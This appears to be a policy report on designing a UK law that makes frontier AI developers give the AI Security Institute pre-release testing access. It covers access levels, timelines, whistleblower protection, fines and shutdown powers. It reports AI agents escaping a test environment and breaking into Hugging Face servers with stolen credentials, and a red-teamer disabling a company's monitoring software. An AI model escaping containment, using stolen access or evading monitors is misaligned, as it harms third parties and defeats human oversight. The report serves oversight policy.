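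| Trigger | American cyber model, 7.2 × 10^25 operations | Chinese open-weight model, 5 × 10^24 | British firm's fine-tuned version, 10^22 extra | British bank's model, 6 × 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | Yes | No | No | No |
| More than 10^26 operations | No | No | No | No |
| Dangerous capability | Yes | Yes, if someone tests it in time | Yes, if someone tests it | No |
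| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| More than a million British users | No | Nobody knows | No | Yes |
| Designation | Yes | Yes, if ministers act in time | Possible, but probably late | Possible, but pointless |

California's compute threshold would cover none of the four models. A threshold based on either revenue or user numbers would cover the bank, whose model AISI has no reason to test, but not the Chinese model. Only a capability threshold would separate the three dangerous models from the harmless one, but nobody can measure capability without access to the models.

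A workable law would set an initial threshold of 10^25 training operations, which ministers could change by secondary legislation. It would list any developer that had trained a model above the threshold or whose earlier model had shown a specified dangerous ability. Ministers could add others on AISI's advice. Listed developers would have to tell AISI about every new general-purpose model, however little compute it used, and AISI would choose which ones to test. Developers would be listed regardless of revenue, though a small one might get more help with the paperwork.

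Under these rules the American laboratory would be on the list, and would stay there even if its next model needed only a tenth as much computing. This deals with the problem in Kaplan's figures, provided Anthropic has trained at least one model above 10^25. The Chinese developer would join the list if ministers designated it or if AISI had found the same ability in one of its earlier models. If this model was its first strong one, AISI would probably see it only after release.

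The bank would have no duties to AISI. The 12-person firm would be the hardest to deal with, since it could turn a public model into a better hacking tool without AISI hearing of it. Parliament could require anyone who deliberately adds a listed dangerous ability to notify AISI before release. A respectable security company would probably comply, but a criminal group would not, which is another reason to test the original model before anyone can download it.

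## What would developers have to hand over, and when?

About 30 days before release, a listed developer should have to give AISI access to a version of the model without its safeguards, the model's written reasoning and the results of the company's own tests. AISI would seldom need its own copy of the model's weights, or trained parameters. It would also need some way to examine models a company uses internally, because some dangers appear long before release. The companies promised some of this at Seoul in 2024, but a court could hardly enforce the wording.

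### Turning the Seoul commitments into law

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. In the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to assess risks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, stay below them and be open about how they did it. Each company also promised that, before the next summit in France, it would publish a safety framework setting this out.

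The table turns three of the promises into duties.

| What the companies promised | What an Act could require | Could a court apply it now? |
|---|---|---|
| To consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Give AISI the access specified in a notice at least 30 days before release | Yes. The court would check a date and a list |
| To share details they cannot publish with trusted bodies, including home governments, "as appropriate" | Give AISI the internal test results, safeguard descriptions and incident records for a named model within five working days of a request | Yes, if the Act lists the documents |
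| Not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds | Do not release a model that exceeds a threshold in regulations until its safeguards meet a published standard | No. Somebody has to write the threshold and the standard first |

The Act would have to name AISI instead of referring to home governments. The promise about thresholds is the hardest to turn into law, because each company sets its own thresholds and can keep the promise by setting them high.

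Companies have a mixed record even on publishing a safety framework, the promise that is easiest to check. Eight of the twenty companies that had signed by November 2025 had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether a company had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) raised a similar concern and recommended that outsiders check whether companies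 follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had by then promised to commission such reviews.

These studies suggest that Parliament would gain little by making the existing frameworks compulsory. A law that specifies an action and a date would be much easier to enforce. The studies mostly assess documents, so they don't show that the companies behave recklessly.

### Six kinds of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap by sorting access into three levels. Black-box access lets testers only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access lets them see some of the model's internal workings or train it further,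 and white-box access lets them inspect and alter any part of the model. The table applies their analysis to the main things AISI might ask for.

| What AISI receives | What testers gain | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary customer interface | They can look for jailbreaks and obvious dangers | Very little |
| A version without safeguards | They can measure abilities that refusals and filters would hide | Someone could misuse a model that refuses nothing |
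| The model's written reasoning | They can tell a refusal from a lack of ability, and look for dangerous intentions | A rival could use it to train a competing model |
| Permission to fine-tune | They can draw out abilities that normal prompts miss | A leak could show criminals how to undo the safeguards |
| Internal documents | They can find gaps in the company's tests and check its claims | Trade secrets about data and training |
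| The weights | They can study the model's inner workings and look for hidden behaviour | Theft of the whole model |

A law that required developers to give testers access only through the ordinary interface would be inadequate, because that interface leaves the safeguards in place and may allow too few requests for reliable results. Developers have often agreed to give AISI versions without safeguards, so requiring them to do so would mostly make existing practice dependable.

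A model's written reasoning is easy for developers to provide, but it may be becoming less useful. In a September letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked how two changes to GPT-6 Astra, "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", would affect oversight. Such techniques let a model do more of its processing without putting it into words. According to the letter, OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra will be less monitorable. A law that entitled AISI only to written reasoning could therefore give it less information with each new model. It would be safer to let AISI ask for deeper access when the reasoning is missing or unreadable.

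Deeper access can also save time. Testers could look at the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word instead of asking a question a thousand times and counting the dangerous answers. Developers have reason to be cautious about sharing these probabilities, because a skilled tester can use them to work out the model's size and parts of its design. Permission to fine-tune matters most for open-weight models.

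Documents can be as useful as access to the model. To review one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR used existing internal papers, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For a separate test, OpenAI only confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own. That assurance is better than nothing, but the full test records would show whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak test.

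The weights are the most valuable thing a developer owns, and AISI can do most of the same research without taking a copy. Charnock and colleagues suggest that testers either use white-box tools through a controlled connection, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's offices. The Act should make one of these the normal method. The main exception is an open-weight model, where the developer is about to publish the weights anyway.

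AISI would not need all of this for every model. Charnock and colleagues think basic access might suit a minor update, while deeper access might suit a large jump in ability or a release decision that depends on the result. AISI should have to explain in each notice why it needs anything beyond the safeguard-free version, the reasoning and the test results.

### Before training, internal use or release?

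**Before training**, there is no model to test, but a developer could tell AISI how large the model will be and how it plans to protect the weights. This would help AISI plan its staffing. Requiring approval at this stage would mean developers needed a licence to train, which is a much bigger step than a testing duty.

**Before internal use**, a model may already be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to a congressional letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026), the break-in appeared to have happened several days before OpenAI knew of it.

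Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators embedded in the company with roughly an employee's access. It has an interest in this proposal because it hopes to do the work itself, but the argument is sound. When an agent misbehaves, the company's monitoring has partly failed too, and AISI would not see that monitoring if it received only the model.

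According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also covered their notes. METR concluded that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for this kind of risk than tests of one model at launch.

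A 30-day test before every internal use would be unworkable, because researchers start using a model while it is still in training. It would make more sense for AISI to inspect each listed developer perhaps twice a year, and for the developer to notify AISI before letting a much stronger model work with little supervision.

The main test should still take place before release, when most of the people who might use a model for fraud or a biological attack cannot reach it and the developer can still change its plans. After a major update, AISI should be able to repeat the tests that the update might affect, which could take a few days rather than another month.

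### A 30-day window

The European code treats 20 working days (about 30 calendar days) as appropriate for most evaluations. In practice, testers have had much less time. AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun tests that failed.

With a longer window, the model may change while AISI is testing it. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and then the final candidates for launch. A law could address the problem the same way, by requiring developers to give AISI both.

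| Date | Developer | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | Sends an early version and its test results so far | Chooses tests and builds the tools for them |
| 1 September | Hands over a nearly finished version, with and without safeguards | Confirms that the access works, which starts the 30 days |
| 10 September | Starts work on a fix | Reports a jailbreak |
| 18 September | Supplies the final version | Repeats the attack and the most important tests |
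| 25 September | Marks errors and trade secrets in the draft report | Corrects the draft |
| 30 September | Receives the final report | Finishes testing |
| 1 October | Releases the model | Keeps access for later tests |

If the company would otherwise have launched on 25 September, a week after finishing the model, the duty delays the launch by six days. If the company gives AISI nothing until the model is finished, the window runs from 18 September to 17 October, and the delay is 23 days. The developer therefore has a good reason to involve AISI before the model is finished.

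The window would be harder for AISI to manage than for any single developer. Between 1 and 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released a total of five models. If both had given AISI 30 days' access and kept the same launch dates, AISI would have had all five at once from 23 to 31 August, when some of its staff were presumably still dealing with the July incident.

AISI would have to reserve full tests for the models most likely to bring something new. If it has not finished testing when the 30 days end, the developer should be free to release the model unless a body with a separate power to delay it has stepped in. Urgent security fixes should be exempt from the start, because developers should not have to wait a month to repair a known weakness.

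### What the state would owe in return

A company that has to hand over its most valuable product is entitled to ask where it will be kept, because attackers target testers too. In 2026 attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. AISI would be a more attractive target because its staff would have access to several companies' unreleased models.

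AISI could adopt precautions that are ordinary in other industries. Charnock and colleagues list accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each tester needs, records of every file opened, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not take them away. The Act could require these and make AISI tell a developer promptly about any breach.

Confidentiality is harder, because the public also has a claim to the results. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised something similar. In negotiations, both companies sought considerable control over publication, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included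 having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone from being embedded at two laboratories at once.

The fear is reasonable, but a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence, but readers could not check much of its reasoning.

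Anthropic could redact anything non-public from that assessment. Three weeks before METR published it, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out narrower terms. According to Sizov (2026), who quotes the terms on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of a model's design. The assessment may have started under older terms.

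An earlier project shows more clearly what a tester gives up when it depends on consent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models, along with the models' raw reasoning and a good deal of private information. Meta took part even though it is absent from AISI's public record. But any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR admitted that its need for good relationships affected which redactions it resisted. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and did not consider central.

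A law could let AISI see everything it needs while limiting what it publishes. A developer would mark the passages it wanted removed and explain how each would help a rival or an attacker. AISI would decide what to remove, and its report would say where it had withheld evidence. A finding should not be kept secret just because it is embarrassing. OpenAI accepted that rule in its agreement with Apollo, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In return, the law should let AISI use a company's secrets only for safety, and not to help British competitors.

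The state should have deadlines as well. AISI might have five working days after a developer's notice to decide whether to test the model, and a failure to reply would count as a decision not to test. A developer should be able to appeal to an independent judge if AISI demands more access than it needs, treats a trivial update as a new model or plans to publish genuinely confidential information. The judge would need security clearance and would have to rule within about a week, because an ordinary court case could take longer than the model stays in use. Testing would continue on everything not in dispute, so that an appeal could not use up the 30 days.

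### Do staff who talk to testers need protection?

Testers learn a lot by talking to the people who built a model, but those people work for the company being examined. In October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety teams. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

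The three published a letter on 8 October. Korbak reported being told, only verbally and without details, that the reason was "the way I communicated with METR", and added that talking to METR was the job. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni was told it was for speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and that Balesni denied sharing any company secrets. Wang was accused of opening an executive's email. Wang said that OpenAI had granted the access for recruitment work and that the IT department had not acted on a request to remove it.

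OpenAI gives a different account. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to a company statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). An internal memo supported the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside assessors. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and METR declined to comment.

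Nobody outside the company can tell from this who is right. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside assessors. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other assessors, so the worst of what they feared did not happen. But Mowshowitz argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

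The case for protection does not depend on settling the dispute over why the employees were dismissed. Wang warned that the message to remaining staff was that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. If employees believe that, they will say less to testers.

British law already protects many workers who report a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. An engineer who tells AISI how a filter works may not be reporting any of those. The Act should therefore state that a truthful answer to AISI is not a breach of contract or confidence, and that a company may not punish someone for giving it. If a company dismissed an employee who had recently spoken to AISI, it would have to give its reasons in writing and prove them to a tribunal.

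Companies would still need to protect their secrets, so the rule should cover what staff tell AISI through a secure channel, but not what they post online, send to a journalist or take from a colleague's inbox. In a case like Korbak's, the rule would force the employer to explain what was wrong with the conversations. It would help someone in Wang's position less, because they would have to show that the complaint about the email was a pretext.

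AISI should also be able to speak to developers' staff without a manager present. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI does not let it publish what employees say unless the company confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. That is a fair rule for publication, but AISI should be free to use unconfirmed information from staff to decide what to test next.

These protections would work best for people employed in Britain, including those in the American companies' London offices. An engineer in San Francisco would probably need an American law, or a promise in the employment contract that the company could not easily withdraw.

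## How could a testing duty be enforced?

Parliament could make it unlawful for a listed developer to release a model in Britain until AISI has had its 30 days to test it, and fine developers that break the rule. British law already contains versions of both powers. Regulators also have milder tools for developers that cooperate poorly, for example by handing over incomplete test results. Peers proposed emergency shutdown powers in the summer of 2026, but those are meant for disasters and would do little to make a company submit to a test.

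Three recent Acts supply most of the precedents. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect users from illegal and harmful material, and Ofcom enforces it. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set rules for the largest technology companies. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine and block takeovers.

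| Tool | British precedent | Maximum penalty | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a refusal | Online Safety Act | Bad publicity | Ofcom publishes its enforcement decisions |
| Information notice | Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue; two years in prison for some offences | First fine in October 2025: £20,000, on the message board 4chan |
| Inspection or a compulsory test | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | 1% of worldwide turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover for each day of delay | No compulsory test publicly known |
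| Fine for breaking the main duty | Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | Largest fine by the end of 2025: £1 million |
| Personal liability of managers | Online Safety Act | Two years in prison | No prosecution publicly known |
| Exclusion from public contracts | Procurement Act 2023 | Usually up to five years' exclusion | Nobody on the debarment list by the end of 2025 |
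| Order to delay or undo | National Security and Investment Act | £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover; five years in prison | 37 final orders by March 2025 |
| Emergency shutdown | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Three months in prison | Emergency powers never used |

### Publicity, information and inspection

The mildest tool is to publish the names of developers that refuse. Ministers currently keep the list of tested models secret, so an Act would have to require AISI to say, within a few days of a launch, whether it had received the model. This would cost almost nothing. It would work best on companies that market themselves as careful, and hardly at all on a company whose customers don't care whether its models are tested. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, newspapers reported it and AISI later got the model, although ministers were also lobbying for access.

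An information notice is a legal demand for specified material by a specified date. It would suit the documents that AISI needs, such as a developer's own test results. British regulators have punished wrong answers as well as missing ones. In 2025 Ofcom fined the company behind OnlyFans £1.05 million under an older law for telling it that the company's age-check software challenged anyone who looked younger than 23, when the real figure was 20. A developer could make a similar mistake about a model's filters.

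Two existing powers are the closest British precedents for a testing duty. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can require a large technology company to perform a specified demonstration or test, and under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can watch one remotely. In both cases the company runs the test and the regulator observes. AISI needs its own staff to choose the prompts and change them as they learn, so a new Act would have to give them that power.

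Ofcom can also enter and inspect business premises, and can make a company pay for an outside expert to examine its systems. The power to require an outside expert might be more useful to AISI. Several listed developers could easily launch in the same month, and AISI could send approved testers to one of them and bill the developer. Inspecting a London office would also reveal little if the model and the people who trained it are in San Francisco.

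### Would a fine of 10% of revenue be enough?

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year and faces a maximum fine of 10% of its revenue, or $5 billion. It has finished a new model and can make an extra month's sales by skipping the test. Assume that the model would raise its revenue by 10% during that month. The gain is then:

$50 billion ÷ 12 × 10% ≈ $417 million

This leaves out the cost of running the model, so it overstates the profit. A company that cares only about money will wait if the fine times the chance of paying it exceeds the gain, so that chance has to be more than 417 ÷ 5,000, or about 8%.

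The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table adds a case in which the developer saves only six days, the delay in the previous section's timetable for a company that involved AISI early, and another in which launching first takes customers worth another $2 billion over time from rivals. The last column uses a fine of 1% of revenue instead of the maximum.

| What the developer gains by skipping the test | Value | Chance of a $5 billion fine needed to deter it | Chance of a $500 million fine needed to deter it |
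|---|---|---|---|
| Six days of extra sales | $83 million | 1.7% | 17% |
| A month of extra sales | $417 million | 8.3% | 83% |
| A month of extra sales and $2 billion from rivals' customers | $2.4 billion | 48% | Even certainty is not enough |

The last column is probably more realistic. The first three companies that Ofcom fined under the Online Safety Act, all in late 2025, paid £20,000, £50,000 and £1 million for their main breaches. Those companies were small compared with a frontier developer, but regulators have to keep fines proportionate and expect companies to appeal, so a first offence would be unlikely to cost a developer $5 billion. The table gives another reason to keep the delay short: a developer that loses six days has much less to gain by cheating than one that loses a month.

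Daily fines would not solve the problem. At the CMA's maximum rate of 5% of daily turnover, this developer would pay about $6.8 million a day, or $205 million over 30 days, which is less than half of what it gained. Daily fines are better suited to getting a developer to hand over overdue documents.

AISI can easily tell when a company refuses to hand over a model. It is much harder to detect a developer that hands over a slightly weaker version or leaves out its worst test result. Regulators could reserve the heaviest fines for such deception, which also does more damage because it would lead AISI to give ministers false reassurance.

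If the duty applies only to release in Britain, however, the developer can launch everywhere else on time and make British customers wait. If Britain supplies 4% of its revenue, a month's wait costs it about $17 million. No sensible company would risk a fine of even $500 million to avoid that loss. A fine could therefore be very effective at preventing illegal launches in Britain but leave British users a month behind, a drawback covered in a later section. The next section covers the separate difficulty of collecting a fine from a company based abroad.

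### Holding managers responsible

A fine may not deter a very rich company, but the threat of prison is more likely to deter its managers. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering an information notice. If the company commits an offence, such as giving false information, and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it, the manager can go to prison for up to two years.

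Some peers wanted to add personal penalties to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal from Baronesses Morgan, Kidron and Ludford that would let regulators fine senior executives when a company broke its duties with their consent or through their neglect. The regulator would first have to explain the allegation and hear the executive's response. A milder amendment, from Ludford and Lord Arbuthnot, would have made boards approve their company's approach to cyber risk and take training in cyber risk.

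SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* reports that supporters of such liability pointed to similar rules in finance and in EU cyber security law. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the bill's company fines were substantial and that later regulations would cover board governance. In finance, for example, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023 over a failed computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. The fine was far smaller than the £48.65 million the bank itself had paid, but executives at other banks will have noticed it.

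Personal criminal liability would be most useful for enforcing a testing duty if it were narrow. One named executive would sign a statement that AISI had received the version of the model the company meant to release and all the test results AISI had asked for. Lying in that statement would be a crime. Engineers who answered testers' questions honestly but mistakenly would face no penalty, because fear of punishment would make them say less.

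ControlAI's draft bill is at the other extreme. Developing superintelligence could lead to life imprisonment, and a court would have to order the model's weights destroyed unless investigators needed them. The draft would also treat individuals partly responsible for a company's offence as having committed it. These penalties might make sense to someone who believes the offence could kill everyone. But they would be absurd for a company that gave AISI nine days instead of 30, and juries would probably refuse to convict.

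### Conditions on public contracts

Ministers could use public contracts to enforce testing without waiting for a testing Act. A department that buys an AI service could require in the contract that AISI has tested the underlying model and will test major updates. The condition would have to be relevant to the contract and proportionate, which should be easy to show for a model that handles health records or defence work.

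The Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers put a supplier on a debarment list, which can exclude it from public contracts generally. But refusing a voluntary test is not a ground for debarment, so Parliament would have to add it. The list has also been slow to start. In February 2025, ministers opened investigations into seven companies connected with the Grenfell Tower fire, then halted them to avoid prejudicing the criminal investigation.

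A contract condition gives a company something to gain from cooperating, which none of the other tools does. Its weakness is that the government also loses out when it excludes a good supplier. It would also have no effect on developers that don't want public work, probably including Chinese companies that publish their weights online.

### Stopping a release

The National Security and Investment Act is the best template for a rule against releasing a model early. Buyers in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI, must notify the government and get its approval before completing certain takeovers. A takeover completed without approval is legally void. Ministers can also freeze a deal while they examine it, and then block it or attach conditions.

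They have used these powers regularly. The government made 15 final orders in 2022/23, five in 2023/24 and 17 in 2024/25, most of which imposed conditions instead of stopping the deal. In the best-known case, ministers ordered the Chinese-owned company Nexperia in November 2022 to sell most of a semiconductor factory in Newport, 16 months after it had taken control of the factory. The order still worked after that delay because the factory had stayed in place. An order made that long after an AI model's release could come too late, because a released model can reach millions of people in a day.

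A testing law should therefore put the waiting period before release, as the 2021 Act does for takeovers, but with much shorter deadlines. Ministers have 30 working days to decide whether to look closely at a takeover and can then take up to 75 more. The wait for a model should normally end after 30 calendar days. If AISI found something alarming, a separate regulator could extend the wait for a limited time, giving its reasons and allowing a quick appeal.

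Voiding a developer's software contracts, as can be done with a takeover, would achieve little once customers have used the model. The Online Safety Act offers a better remedy against a developer that launches a model without the required testing. Under the Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies, app stores or internet providers to stop serving an offending website. A similar order could bar cloud companies and app stores from supplying an untested model to British customers, though it would do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

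Peers proposed two stronger versions in the summer of 2026. Lord Clement-Jones's clause on AISI would have let the institute set safety standards for frontier systems, inspect them and suspend those that failed. AISI could have used these powers only when a system posed a material risk to essential services, and ministers would have had to provide for appeals. The clause is close to a workable law, except that it would have made AISI responsible for both testing systems and enforcing the standards.

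The other clause, from Kidron, Clement-Jones and Baroness Harding, would have required AISI's approval before certain AI products became available in Britain. Developers would have had to show that their products were "not capable" of crossing listed red lines, such as evading shutdown or helping hostile groups develop weapons. No current test can show that, so AISI could have approved nothing unless it started certifying models as safe on weak evidence.

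### What can the European Commission do?

The EU's AI Act already combines several of these tools. The European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If those are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can require access to the model through its ordinary interface or by deeper technical means, including access to the source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

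The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It applies to developers that refuse access for an evaluation as well as those that break the substantive rules. For the company in the example above, 3% would be $1.5 billion, so the expected fine would outweigh the $417 million gain only if the chance of paying it exceeded 28%.

Developers have had obligations under these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under the rules. It may have used its milder powers without outsiders knowing, because it does not have to announce evaluations or requests for information.

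Four months is too short to judge the system. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. A frontier developer might release half a dozen models in two years.

The European powers are also a poor substitute for a test before launch. They mainly let the Commission check whether a developer is meeting its obligations for a model on the European market, and the law does not require developers to wait for an official test before release. Britain could copy the right to deeper access and the specific penalty for refusing it, and add a waiting period.

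### Should ministers be able to shut AI down?

Sobel (2026) first proposed a British "kill switch" in the Commons, in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, with the support of 11 other MPs, including two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent. It would have let ministers shut down data centres, or AI systems used in them, when AI threatened people's lives, essential services or national security (as summarised in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). The Lords version, from Clement-Jones, Kidron and Harding, put duties on AI companies as well as on data centre operators. Clement-Jones called it a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (2026).

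A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things before giving an order:

- Something had compromised an important computer network.
- An AI system had caused the problem or contributed to it.
- The result could be catastrophic, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe loss of life.

The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Companies would have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line open to the government and hold regular drills. They could have restarted after a shutdown only once they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The High Court could have cancelled the government's enforcement measures or awarded compensation.

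As drafted, the clause set a prison sentence of up to two years for failing to prepare or failing to follow the rules on restarting, but the offence did not include disobeying the shutdown order itself. Ministers would have had to cover that in regulations, which seems a strange thing to leave until later.

The government rejected the proposed "kill switch" on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Its main argument was that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to the BBC, as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said a switch would "do little to protect you" from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

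Enforcement would be limited because most frontier models run on computers abroad, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. If the UK ordered users to stop running such a model, British hospitals would comply, but a criminal group could keep running its own copy.

But the peers wanted only to stop a system from damaging British infrastructure. If an agent working inside an electricity company starts cutting off customers, disconnecting it helps even if the same model is still running in Texas. The government's objection does not apply to that case. The government evidently accepts that local action can be worthwhile, because its proposed vendor-related directions would let a minister order an electricity company to stop using a dangerous product.

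A better objection is that a shutdown could disrupt services people rely on. A data centre may run a misbehaving model alongside a hospital's patient records and a supermarket's payments, and an order to close the building would stop all of them. Even an order aimed at one model could disrupt every organisation that relies on it. Kelly argued in a report on the peers' call that British organisations also need to depend less on foreign technology, which would make a shutdown less disruptive. In the meantime, a minister might hesitate to use the power for this reason, or use it and cause more harm than the AI system would have done.

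Ministers may not need a new power for the worst cases. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. These lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does. The Act's definition of an emergency is broad enough to cover an AI system that was disrupting energy or communications. But emergency regulations cannot supply a shutdown mechanism that nobody built beforehand, or a record of which services depend on which model. The drills and secure lines were therefore the most valuable part of the peers' clause. Parliament could require them without deciding who may order a shutdown.

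Two American congressmen introduced a similar bill in July, according to *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* (Scroxton, 2026). It would matter more than a British one if it passed, because the American government has jurisdiction over the companies and many of the computers that run their models. The bill was still at a very early stage in September.

None of these shutdown powers would help AISI with an uncooperative developer. A company that refuses to hand over an unreleased model has not compromised a network or put lives at immediate risk, so its refusal would not meet the first condition of the peers' test. Ministers would need to use the ordinary ban on release instead.

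## Can British law bind foreign developers, and would it duplicate American testing?

British law can bind the large American developers fairly well, because they have offices, staff and paying customers in Britain. It has little power over a company with none of these. The US government also tests frontier models before release, but it keeps its rules secret and does not have to tell Britain what it finds. The two governments have good reason to share the work, but US testing does little to justify Britain going without a testing duty.

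### Four links to Britain

Parliament can legislate for people and companies anywhere in the world, but British courts assume that an Act does not apply abroad unless its wording shows that Parliament meant it to. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office could not make KBR, an American engineering company, hand over documents it kept outside Britain, even though KBR had British subsidiaries. Parliament would therefore have to state in a testing Act that it covers foreign developers and models stored abroad.

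The Online Safety Act does something similar for websites, covering foreign services that have a significant number of British users or target the British market. A testing Act could use that link, or any of the three others in the table.

| Link to Britain | What it would let the government do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Services for British users | Ban the service until AISI has tested the model | An unreleased model has no users |
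| A British office | Deliver legal papers, question staff and seize assets | The British subsidiary may not control the model |
| British business customers | Order customers to stop using the model | Nobody is using it before launch |
| British data centres | Order the operator to stop running the model | The developer can train and run it abroad |

Before launch, a new model may have no link to Britain, but its developer usually has one through the models it already sells there, so Parliament could attach the duty to the company. A listed developer that did business in Britain would have to give AISI each new frontier model, even one it planned to sell only to Americans. That would have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic sold other Claude models in Britain at the time. To make this easier for Washington to accept, the Act could delay release only in Britain and let the developer launch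 elsewhere at any time.

### 4chan refused to pay

4chan is an American message board with no staff or equipment in Britain. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) shows how little a British regulator can do to such a company. In April 2025 Ofcom demanded the site's assessment of the risks from illegal content. It got no reply, opened an investigation in June and fined 4chan £20,000 in October. On 19 March 2026 it fined the site another £520,000, including £450,000 for failing to keep children away from pornography. It also threatened daily penalties of up to £800 in total until 1 June. 4chan ridiculed the new fine and had not paid the earlier one, according to City AM's *'Here's a picture of a hamster'*.

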